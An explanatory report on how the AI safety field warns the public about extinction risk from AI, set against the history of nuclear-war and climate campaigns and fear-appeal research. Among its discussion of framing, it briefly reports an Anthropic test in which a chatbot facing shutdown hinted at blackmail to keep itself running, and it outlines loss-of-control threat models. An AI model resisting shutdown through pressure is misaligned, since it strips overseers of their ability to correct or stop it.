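# Public communication about existential risk from AI

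## The claim, the audiences and how the effort began

Public communication about existential risk from AI is the effort to tell people outside the field that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Most of it comes from the AI safety field, the researchers, campaigners and funders who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They started around 2000 with mailing lists and blog posts. They now also use bestselling books, a cinema documentary, paid YouTube videos, open letters and public resignations.

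### The claim

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system's goals match what people want. If a company builds one anyway, the system might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say in what happens next.

Most of the argument depends on the point about wants. Developers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and they can only partly read its inner workings, so they cannot write a value into the code and know that the system has adopted it. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, told American radio listeners that the methods behind ChatGPT have also made it harder to align AI with human interests. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, sets out the rest of the reasoning.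 According to its best-known proponents, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version is better still at the research, and this repeats until one system exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability. By then, they argue, its goals bear little resemblance to anything its makers intended. It can be lethal without malice, because keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve those goals.

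Many people who worry about AI, including Collier, reject parts of that story. According to Collier, most researchers in the field doubt the sudden runaway and expect several competing systems to grow more capable over years, with chances to catch them misbehaving. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides expert fears into people losing control of AI and people using it to make weapons, such as biological ones. The weapons risk is easier to explain to someone who has never thought about AI, because losing control to a machine has no precedent.

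The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the strongest version of the claim. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) quoted the book by its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several other people's estimates of the odds: 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and over 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction.

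Most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" that draw attention from harms AI already does. Surveys of researchers have not settled the matter, partly because the answer depends on the question. The group AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers about the future of AI, including the risk of extinction, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers complained the results leaned towards alarm. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University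 College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, existential threat was not the main answer. The two surveys' findings need not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry more about a nearer problem.

The odds are hard to communicate. Inside a lab, Axios observes, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a level of risk at which nobody would board a plane.

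### Three audiences

Communicators have had three groups in mind, and they want something different from each.

The smallest audience is talented people who might change careers. A few hundred good recruits can create a research field, and such people will read long, difficult texts. Yudkowsky's blog posts reached this audience, and Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the work because of him, directly or indirectly.

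Elites are the people who already have influence: laboratory executives, senior academics, legislators and their staff. People in the field want them to make decisions, such as requiring testing or funding safety research, and have mostly approached them through private meetings, expert reports and respected go-betweens.

The third audience is everybody else. Campaigners hope that enough people will care about the risk to put pressure on governments, which doesn't require millions of them to master the technical argument. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes one member of this audience, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from dropping her children at elementary school when she came across posts by AI insiders about human extinction and stopped abruptly.

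A message that suits one group can fail with another. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the MIRI book describes a dispute within the field over which tone to use. Incrementalists favour a moderate, careful tone because it keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful tones and would respond to someone who states the case bluntly. Each side also believes the message it prefers, so neither has had to choose between saying what it believes and saying what it thinks will work.

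### Four periods

Scientists raised the possibility soon after the first computers ran. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Fiction reached far more people, from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots exterminate humanity, to the *Terminator* films. Organised effort came later, through the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He then concluded that the project was dangerous and changed the institute's purpose. It became MIRI in 2013. The core arguments appeared mostly between 2005 and 2008, on mailing lists and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

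From 2014 to 2022, public communication relied mainly on serious books for educated readers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2014, and other academics followed with their own books. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking occasionally made headlines on the subject. But most of the field's money and effort went into research.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months existential risk from AI was in the general news. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated purpose was to make it easier for experts to voice the worry. Many outlets reported it, including NPR (2023). The field had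 not planned for such an opening. In a forum post titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one member asked why nobody had spent the previous decade on media training and explanatory material.

In 2025 and 2026, communicators deliberately targeted the general public. The MIRI book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, a documentary opened in cinemas, and nonprofits began paying YouTube and TikTok creators. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted over 110 million views within days.

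### Why elites came first

In 2016, Karnofsky explained the reasoning of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years, but thought it might easily be a century away. On that timetable, a donor does best by growing a field slowly. Few people knew both machine learning and the risks, so Karnofsky wanted fellowships and academic centres to train more of them, which he called "pipeline building". An early grant went to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the grant was worth $5.5 million, out of about $7.5 million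 that Open Philanthropy had given to the cause by then.

Karnofsky also thought publicity could do harm and already had. Drawing attention to the risk had led to crude media portrayals. These could lead to regulation of AI systems that were mostly harmless and useful in 2016, and could turn AI researchers against the subject.

Others feared that public attention might set companies or governments racing to build the technology, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" being ordinary people) recalls. This fear had some support, since Bostrom's book helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. There was also doubt that lay audiences could follow the argument. The forum essay *The Social Alignment Problem* recounts the reasoning that if fellow computer enthusiasts struggled with it, the average person had no chance. Its author then tried the argument on some non-technical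 friends, who agreed at once. Friends are easier to persuade than most audiences, but most of the pessimists had not tested the argument even on them.

The strategy achieved much of what it set out to do. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over a decade, the Inquirer reports, and people from the pipeline took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with contributing to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

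### The turn to the public

Those gains were easy to reverse. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Opponents had meanwhile organised. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched a network of political funds with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry, which makes private access to officials count for less.

MIRI had changed course earlier and for a different reason. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as the institute's new top priority. MIRI's staff had come to doubt that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had grown somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt development. Unlike a research programme, a treaty that stops a major industry almost certainly cannot succeed without the public knowing about it. Karnofsky's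 case for patience had also weakened, because it assumed that decades remained.

Some in the field still think the turn is a mistake. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht points out that technical demands go out of date. A movement built on pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be demanding something unworkable, and movements change their demands more slowly than experts revise a briefing. This is a strong objection to numerical thresholds but a much weaker one to a simple demand such as a ban on superintelligence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gave the main reply, telling Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that whichever constituencies get involved will shape the result.

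### Salience, frame, messenger and efficacy

Four ideas from the study of persuasion come up constantly in this work.

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. For example, better fire doors have support but very little salience if most tenants say yes when asked whether their building needs them, but talk about the lift when asked what is wrong with the building.

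A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. For example, a parent can recommend a bicycle helmet by talking about head injuries or by mentioning that professionals wear one. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer that one of his videos flopped at first. It was about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing a shutdown hinted at blackmail to keep itself running. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the same research paper, and the video then reached 10 million views.

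The *messenger* is whoever the audience sees as the source. People hear a warning about their brakes differently when it comes from a friend who repairs cars than when it comes from a garage that sells brakes. Hubinger faced this problem in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public and many people took the extinction warning for marketing.

*Efficacy* is the belief that a remedy exists and that one can help to bring it about. A landlord who frightens residents by telling them the wiring is dangerous can give them something to do by adding that the electrician needs access on Tuesday. The campaign group ControlAI, on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, follows the threat of extinction immediately with a proposed ban and a button marked "take action". John Sherman, who runs a group that explains the risk to general audiences, told Transformer that the job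 is mainly to persuade people "that they can make a difference".

### From reach to policy

A campaign aimed at the public has to reach people, get them to take in the message, convince them it is credible, and persuade them to rank the issue above other worries. Some of them must then act, for example by voting, calling a legislator or joining a march, and finally a government or company has to change course. People drop out at every stage, so reaching a large audience does not guarantee success at later steps. MIRI reports millions of views for its authors' interviews and adds that coverage is not the goal.

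Belief that AI threatens humanity is more widespread than many campaigners once expected. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. Salience lagged well behind belief. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). As for action, a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The drop from belief to salience to action is steep, but these figures come from different populations and all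 predate Coxon's resignation, so they cannot be combined to measure its rate.

Trippenbach and colleagues put most weight on salience, or how high the public ranks an issue. Drawing on political research, they argue that when an issue ranks low, institutions and well-connected interests decide policy, whatever people tell pollsters. Several members of the team work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have a stake in public mobilisation, but their argument would explain why there has been so little AI regulation despite majority support for it.

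A warning can also influence lawmakers without going through voters. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book affected their thinking. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and by September had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Over those months Sanders also heard from Americans angry about jobs, power bills and data centres, and nobody outside the senator's office can say whether the meeting or that anger influenced him more.

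## What warnings about nuclear war achieved

Public warnings about nuclear war are the closest precedent for warnings about human extinction from AI. Scientists, novelists, film-makers and marchers gave them for four decades, and by the 1980s social scientists were measuring the results. Historians also have Ronald Reagan's diary and interviews with the officials around him as evidence of how he responded to the warnings as president in the 1980s.

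### From the scientists to the Freeze

The first people to warn the public about nuclear war were scientists who had built the bomb. In late 1945, Manhattan Project scientists set up a lobby in Washington and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wanted civilians rather than the military to run atomic energy in the United States, and an international body to control it worldwide. They won civilian control in 1946, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, but failed to get international control, which needed Soviet consent that alarming Americans could not produce. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, quotes the commission's chairman complaining in 1947 that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would get the country nowhere.

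In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editors moved the hands as their judgement of the danger changed, to four minutes in 1981 and to three at the end of 1983. The clock isn't based on a measurement, but each move gives journalists a reason to write about the danger again. Its effect on public opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the crises that prompt the moves.

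John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which follows six survivors through the bombing and the weeks after it, filled an entire issue of *The New Yorker* in August 1946. The issue sold out, and a radio network broadcast a reading of the article. Yet it does not seem to have changed the average American's view of the bombing. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed four decades of surveys and found that the typical person still thought the bombing necessary and proper, but rejected any further use of the weapons. Americans did not adopt Hersey's focus on people either. When asked to picture a nuclear war, they described wrecked buildings and general ruin more than injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human misery.

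Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, which Stanley Kramer filmed two years later, is set in Australia as fallout from a northern war drifts south. The characters know roughly when they will die and that nothing they do can make a difference, so they carry on with ordinary tasks such as planning a garden. The film worried Eisenhower's cabinet enough that they discussed it. Public fear of fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended most atmospheric tests, but by then scientists had also found fallout in milk and campaigners were specifically asking for an end to testing, so nobody can say how much the story contributed.

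In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell argued that extinction would be worse than even an enormous number of deaths, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. People who worry about existential risk from AI now make the same argument. Schell proposed reinventing world politics, which gave readers little to ask of a legislator. The book reached a much larger audience indirectly through *The Day After*, whose screenwriter listed it among his sources.

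In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". The technical paper appeared in *Science* two months later. Critics objected that he had gone to the public first, and when some later models showed milder cooling, opponents used them to dismiss the warning as exaggerated. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to act, though he was speaking long after the event. The publicity affected Americans less than its volume would suggest. Survey data in Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago show that people's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when Sagan's article and *The Day After* appeared.

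The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign was the largest of these efforts. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. According to Overpeck, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze by 1982, although just as many doubted that the Soviets would keep to one. Catholic bishops, Presbyterians and American Baptists endorsed it, and hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York that June. Reagan's administration had unintentionally helped the campaign by expanding the arsenal, as had a defence official who told a journalist that Americans could survive a nuclear war in covered ditches "if there are enough shovels to go around".

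### The film and its audience

The television network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. It follows a doctor, a farming family, students and airmen around Kansas City and nearby Lawrence through a few ordinary days, a missile attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. The film never makes clear who fired first, and no character argues for a policy. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film, while Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, estimate over 80 million. Either number is more than a third of the US population at the time.

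The argument over the film drew much of that audience. Anti-nuclear groups got hold of copies months early and organised viewing parties, with discussion guides and local telephone numbers for people who wanted to do something. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives attacked the film as propaganda before they had seen it, which added to the publicity. But ABC refused to run an advertisement for a toll-free anti-nuclear number during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

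The White House had also planned a response. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy was already based on that fact.

### What changed and what did not

Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on arms and nuclear war were much the same before and after. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. The team also checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new mass movement. Because both surveys took place on the same night, little else could have happened between them, but they could not detect a change that takes a week to develop.

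In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. By the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to respondents, and they thought their chances of surviving one were lower and wanted less to survive it. They also believed less strongly that their own political action could help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activity, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not seen it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the public controversy. Because the whole country was exposed to that controversy, the study had no unexposed group for comparison, so other news that autumn may account for some of the change.

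Fiske's review draws on dozens of studies of the film, which consistently found that people thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks before the effect faded. Their expectations about shelters, food, medical care and the chance of rebuilding became bleaker. Studies with national, local and classroom samples repeatedly found no effect on policy preferences, including attitudes to arms control and defence spending. Researchers had already found that an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, made viewers more anxious without changing their policy views.

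This was partly because support for a mutual freeze already stood at 77%, which left few people to win over. The film also did not discuss policy, and viewers interpreted it through what they already believed. Overpeck describes a television news programme that interviewed two families, one in favour of disarmament and the other in favour of deterrence. Both thought the film was against nuclear weapons, but the first family hoped it would shake complacent people into action, while the second called it psychological warfare.

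The studies disagree about whether the film changed people's sense that they could influence matters of war and peace. Fiske reports essentially no effect, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found a decline. Neither result is encouraging for campaigners, because none of this research suggests that the film made people feel more capable.

The film did lead some viewers to ring anti-nuclear groups, mostly to learn more rather than to volunteer. The panic that commentators had predicted did not happen, and crisis hotlines stayed largely quiet. Researchers telephoned parents the night after the broadcast for *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) and found that the film had not upset children very much overall, though older children were more upset than younger ones.

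### Did the film change Reagan?

A film that does not change public opinion could still matter if it persuades one powerful viewer. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including the film of the same name, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, said in 2023 that it "certainly changed one person's mind" and may have helped to prevent a nuclear war (Far Out, *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War*). Meyer has dismissed as a myth the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the 1987 arms treaty.

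Reagan's diary supports the smaller claim that the film strengthened his feelings without changing his policy preferences, much as it did for other viewers. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October, and in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Two days before the broadcast, in another *Diary Entry* (1983), he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that the administration would "take over" and present as a reason to continue its policy.

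In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes Reagan declaring in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This was eighteen months before Reagan saw *The Day After*, so a 2026 opinion piece in Jewish World Review was wrong to suggest that he learned from the film that nuclear war was unwinnable.

Reagan did change his tone. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the common interests of the two superpowers, and the official who wrote it says Reagan meant Soviet leaders to take it seriously. But several events in the preceding months could have prompted the change. In early November the Soviet military had reacted with alarm to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed a nuclear war. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president had this on his mind during a trip to Asia that month, according to the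 National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. In the diary entry where he dismissed the film as propaganda, Reagan also described a "most sobering" briefing on America's own nuclear war plan and wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. The film may have made that briefing easier to picture, since Craig quotes Reagan comparing a military briefing with the events on screen. But nothing in the diary identifies the film as the cause of the change. Overpeck finds that it had no immediate effect on foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe.

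### How the Freeze reached policy

Wittner explains the change without referring to the film. He relies largely on interviews with Reagan's officials, who describe a government under pressure from the anti-nuclear movement well before November 1983. From spring 1982, McFarlane ran a group drawn from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. Its members had to make at least four public appearances within thirty days to argue against the Freeze. The administration also lobbied Congress hard against the Freeze, which never became policy.

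The movement influenced policy in other ways. Congress repeatedly rejected plans for a large new missile, the MX, and eventually paid for fifty of the two hundred that Reagan wanted. Senators who voted for the money expected serious disarmament talks in return. McFarlane said the White House needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get its weapons funded. Western European governments had agreed to host new American missiles and faced enormous demonstrations, so they pressed Washington to negotiate. The Dutch delayed their decision until 1985. At home, Reagan's campaign strategist considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in the 1984 election.

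The treaty that followed grew out of an offer that some officials never expected the Soviets to accept. In November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviets would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and the Americans would not install theirs. One arms control official told Wittner that the administration chose it so that talks would fail and deployment could go ahead, while the public heard an offer of disarmament. Other officials denied this, but all of them connected the proposal to anti-nuclear feeling. Margaret Thatcher, who had backed the zero option, later admitted that she had hoped the Soviets would refuse it. In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped a condition that had blocked a separate deal on these missiles, telling colleagues that this would be a response to world opinion. By then the administration had defended the zero option for years and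 could not easily abandon it. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December.

Some politicians and historians credit the American military build-up instead. George Bush said in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. Wittner replies that former Soviet leaders deny that the build-up intimidated them, and that Reagan's officials describe adapting to public pressure. Recollections can be self-serving, but several of these officials were hawks with no obvious reason to credit protesters. Their testimony makes it likely that the movement pushed the administration towards negotiation, but it doesn't show that the movement would have led to a treaty with a different Soviet leader.

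### How fear appeals work

*The Day After* was a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. The best-known model of how people respond to fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992.

In Witte's model, someone who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they pay no further attention. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to do it. If they believe both, they act on the danger, for instance by booking a vaccination. If they see no workable remedy, they stay afraid and deal with the fear instead. They might change the subject, decide that the risk is exaggerated or conclude that the messenger is manipulating them. On this account,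 making a message more frightening without adding a remedy can lead people to avoid or dismiss it.

The main meta-analysis is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), in which Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling over 27,000 people. Across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who received a frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, which put the average recipient ahead of about 61% of that group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had roughly twice the effect of those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the prediction in Witte's model that they sometimes do. *Threatening Communication* (Peters and colleagues, 2013) was stricter, including only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In those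 experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Most of this research is about health, where a person can remove much of the danger alone. The figure of 0.29 may not apply to political action against a shared threat, such as freezing a nuclear arsenal, which nobody can do alone.

The model fits much of what happened in 1983. Americans already thought a nuclear war would be catastrophic, and about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. They had little confidence that they could prevent one, and the film did nothing to change that. The low mood that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded looks like people managing their fear. The rise in viewers' intentions to act fits less well, unless the viewing parties and telephone numbers gave some people the remedy that the script left out.

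Fiske compared two small groups, anti-nuclear activists and survivalists. The activists thought about nuclear war often and wrote to Congress, believing that citizens could prevent a war but could not expect to survive one. The survivalists also thought war was likely, but they built shelters because they believed that nobody could prevent it and that a prepared family could live through it. Fiske advised campaigners to pair every frightening message with an action that ordinary people can take and believe will work.

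### How far the comparison with AI holds

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, cite *The Day After* as a success that extinction warnings about AI cannot repeat. They say the film changed opinion and policy because audiences could connect it with real events. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people in Europe and Asia had lived through the bombing of their cities. An AI takeover has no such precedent, so they expect most people to find the warning abstract and dismiss it.

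The surveys from 1983 don't support the premise about opinion. The film made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks, but support for particular policies stayed the same. The argument about images is also weaker than it looks. Americans had known about Hiroshima for almost forty years, but before the film they mostly pictured nuclear war in the abstract. Few of them had seen a bombed city in person. The two-hour drama made their expectations more detailed, so a film can supply at least some of the images that an audience lacks. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid reminders of death, but Fiske reports that after the film people were far less likely to say they put nuclear war out of their minds.

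Audiences for AI warnings have images too. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have given people familiar ways to imagine losing control, but worry that such films make the danger look like fantasy. Real incidents don't look like fantasy. Millions watched Spartz's video about the chatbot that resorted to blackmail in a test. Trippenbach and colleagues' data show that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Such incidents are evidence that AI systems can do things their makers did not want, but they are still a long way from extinction, and viewers have to imagine the rest. People who knew what had happened to Hiroshima had to imagine much less to picture the same happening to Kansas City.

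Hiroshima proved that the weapons worked, so in 1983 Reagan and the antinuclear marchers agreed about what a warhead would do to a city and disagreed about policy. With AI, people disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Nuclear winter is a closer match because Sagan used climate models to describe an event that had never happened, and much of the debate that followed was about the models.

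The Nuclear Freeze campaign had a short demand that anyone could repeat, and the demand to ban superintelligence is about as short. But governments could count missiles, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet, so regulators would have to decide which AI systems come too close to it. Most chatbot users also say that chatbots help them, whereas people had no personal use for nuclear weapons.

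The Freeze also had an advantage because protesters could slow the arms race by persuading a legislature to withhold money or permission. Congress had to pay for the MX missile, and European governments had to accept missiles on their soil. AI companies raise most of their money privately, so campaigners who want to stop them generally need a legislature to pass a new law, which is harder than getting it to refuse a budget request. Data centres are a partial exception, because companies often need local permission to build them.

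## What climate campaigns found out about fear, hope and messengers

Climate change gave researchers many more chances to test warnings than nuclear war had. From 2004 they surveyed audiences of climate films, and later they tracked purchases and tested messages against each other on tens of thousands of volunteers. People who worry about AI draw on this work. The forum post *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* uses two of the film studies to argue for a feature film about human extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues list *An Inconvenient Truth* among films that mobilised the public. The studies found that the films worried viewers, but that the worry seldom led to lasting action.

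### Asking film audiences

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood disaster film released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a sudden ice age. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed a representative sample of Americans a week before the release and another sample four weeks later. The second survey included extra viewers of the film so that there were enough to compare with everyone else. In a later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of other people. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own habits.

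People who buy a ticket for a film about climate disaster may already have cared more about climate change. The differences remained after Leiserowitz adjusted for demographics and politics, but he could not adjust for differences that weren't measured. The film can also have had only a small effect on national opinion, because about 10% of the population saw it. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised concern nationally by about one point. That is a lot of people, but too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect.

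For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow* at a cinema in Norwich, England. Only 5% had come because climate or environmental films interested them. After the film, their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, though they also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species. But they thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes, and the average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. In a discussion group a month later, one viewer complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

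*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary built around a lecture by Al Gore, the former US vice-president, so its viewers did not have to separate fact from fiction. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one group of cinema-goers and one of students. Watching the film increased their knowledge of the causes of warming, their concern about it and their willingness to cut their emissions. When Nolan followed up with the students a month later, this willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

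The longest follow-up concerns *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film in which a survivor in the ruined world of 2055 asks why nobody acted in time. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, recruited 241 viewers at an Edinburgh cinema and followed 104 of them for fifteen months. The share who thought they could do something about climate change rose from 89% before the film to 94% straight after it, then fell to 87% fifteen months later. The share who thought lobbying politicians was worthwhile fell from 89% to 80%, but the Copenhagen climate summit had ended without a binding treaty in the meantime, and Howell had no comparison group that could separate the film's effect from that of the news.

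Howell also checked whether people did what they had planned. Ten weeks after seeing the film, twenty viewers said it had led them to plan that year's holidays without flying. Eleven kept to the plan and nine flew, which is almost exactly what Howell would have expected if the plan had made no difference. Viewers who had decided against flying for other reasons were much more likely to keep to their decision.

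These viewers were unusual because 87% had been "very concerned" about climate change before the film started. A documentary about a danger mostly attracts people who already worry about it, so it can do little to change their minds. The Norwich audience had come for the special effects, so *The Day After Tomorrow* reached people *The Age of Stupid* could not.

### Counting carbon offsets

Viewers are also poor judges of how a film affected them. Fifteen months later, many of Howell's respondents credited *The Age of Stupid* with habits they had earlier attributed to something else.

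Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, avoided the difficulty by using sales records instead of questioning viewers. The records covered 12,902 carbon offsets that the nonprofit Carbonfund sold between March 2006 and March 2008. An offset is a payment to a project that reduces carbon emissions, such as a renewable energy scheme, to make up for the buyer's own emissions. The distributor of *An Inconvenient Truth* gave Jacobsen a list of all 1,389 US zip codes where cinemas had shown the film. He compared purchases by people within ten miles of those places with purchases by people further away.

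A plain comparison would have misled him, because people near the cinemas bought more offsets in every month, whether the film was on or not. Sales were also growing everywhere. Jacobsen therefore measured how much more purchases rose near the cinemas than far from them while the film was showing:

effect = (change near the cinemas) − (change far from the cinemas)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The first subtraction, within each area, removes fixed differences between the two kinds of place. The second removes the effects of anything that happened across the whole country, such as a hot summer or a national news story.

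In June and July 2006, offset purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. The effect shrank with distance, up to about fifteen miles, and was close to zero by the fifth month. Most of these offsets covered one year, so people who still felt the same would have bought another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund sent no renewal reminders, so some buyers may have forgotten.

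This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the buyers spent about $100 each and did not know that anyone would study them, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Sales in the two areas moved in parallel before the film arrived and after it left, so any other cause would have had to raise sales only near those cinemas and only in those two months.

The 50% increase was from a very small number of sales. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to 182 extra sales at Carbonfund, worth $16,150. If other sellers gained as much, the extra offsets cancelled a year's emissions from about 5,500 American homes. He concludes that the film can only have mattered if the offsets were a sign of a wider change. There may have been one, since the share of Americans who blamed warming on human activity rose from 41% to 50% around the time of the film's release. But as The Conversation points out, that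 does not show that the film caused the rise.

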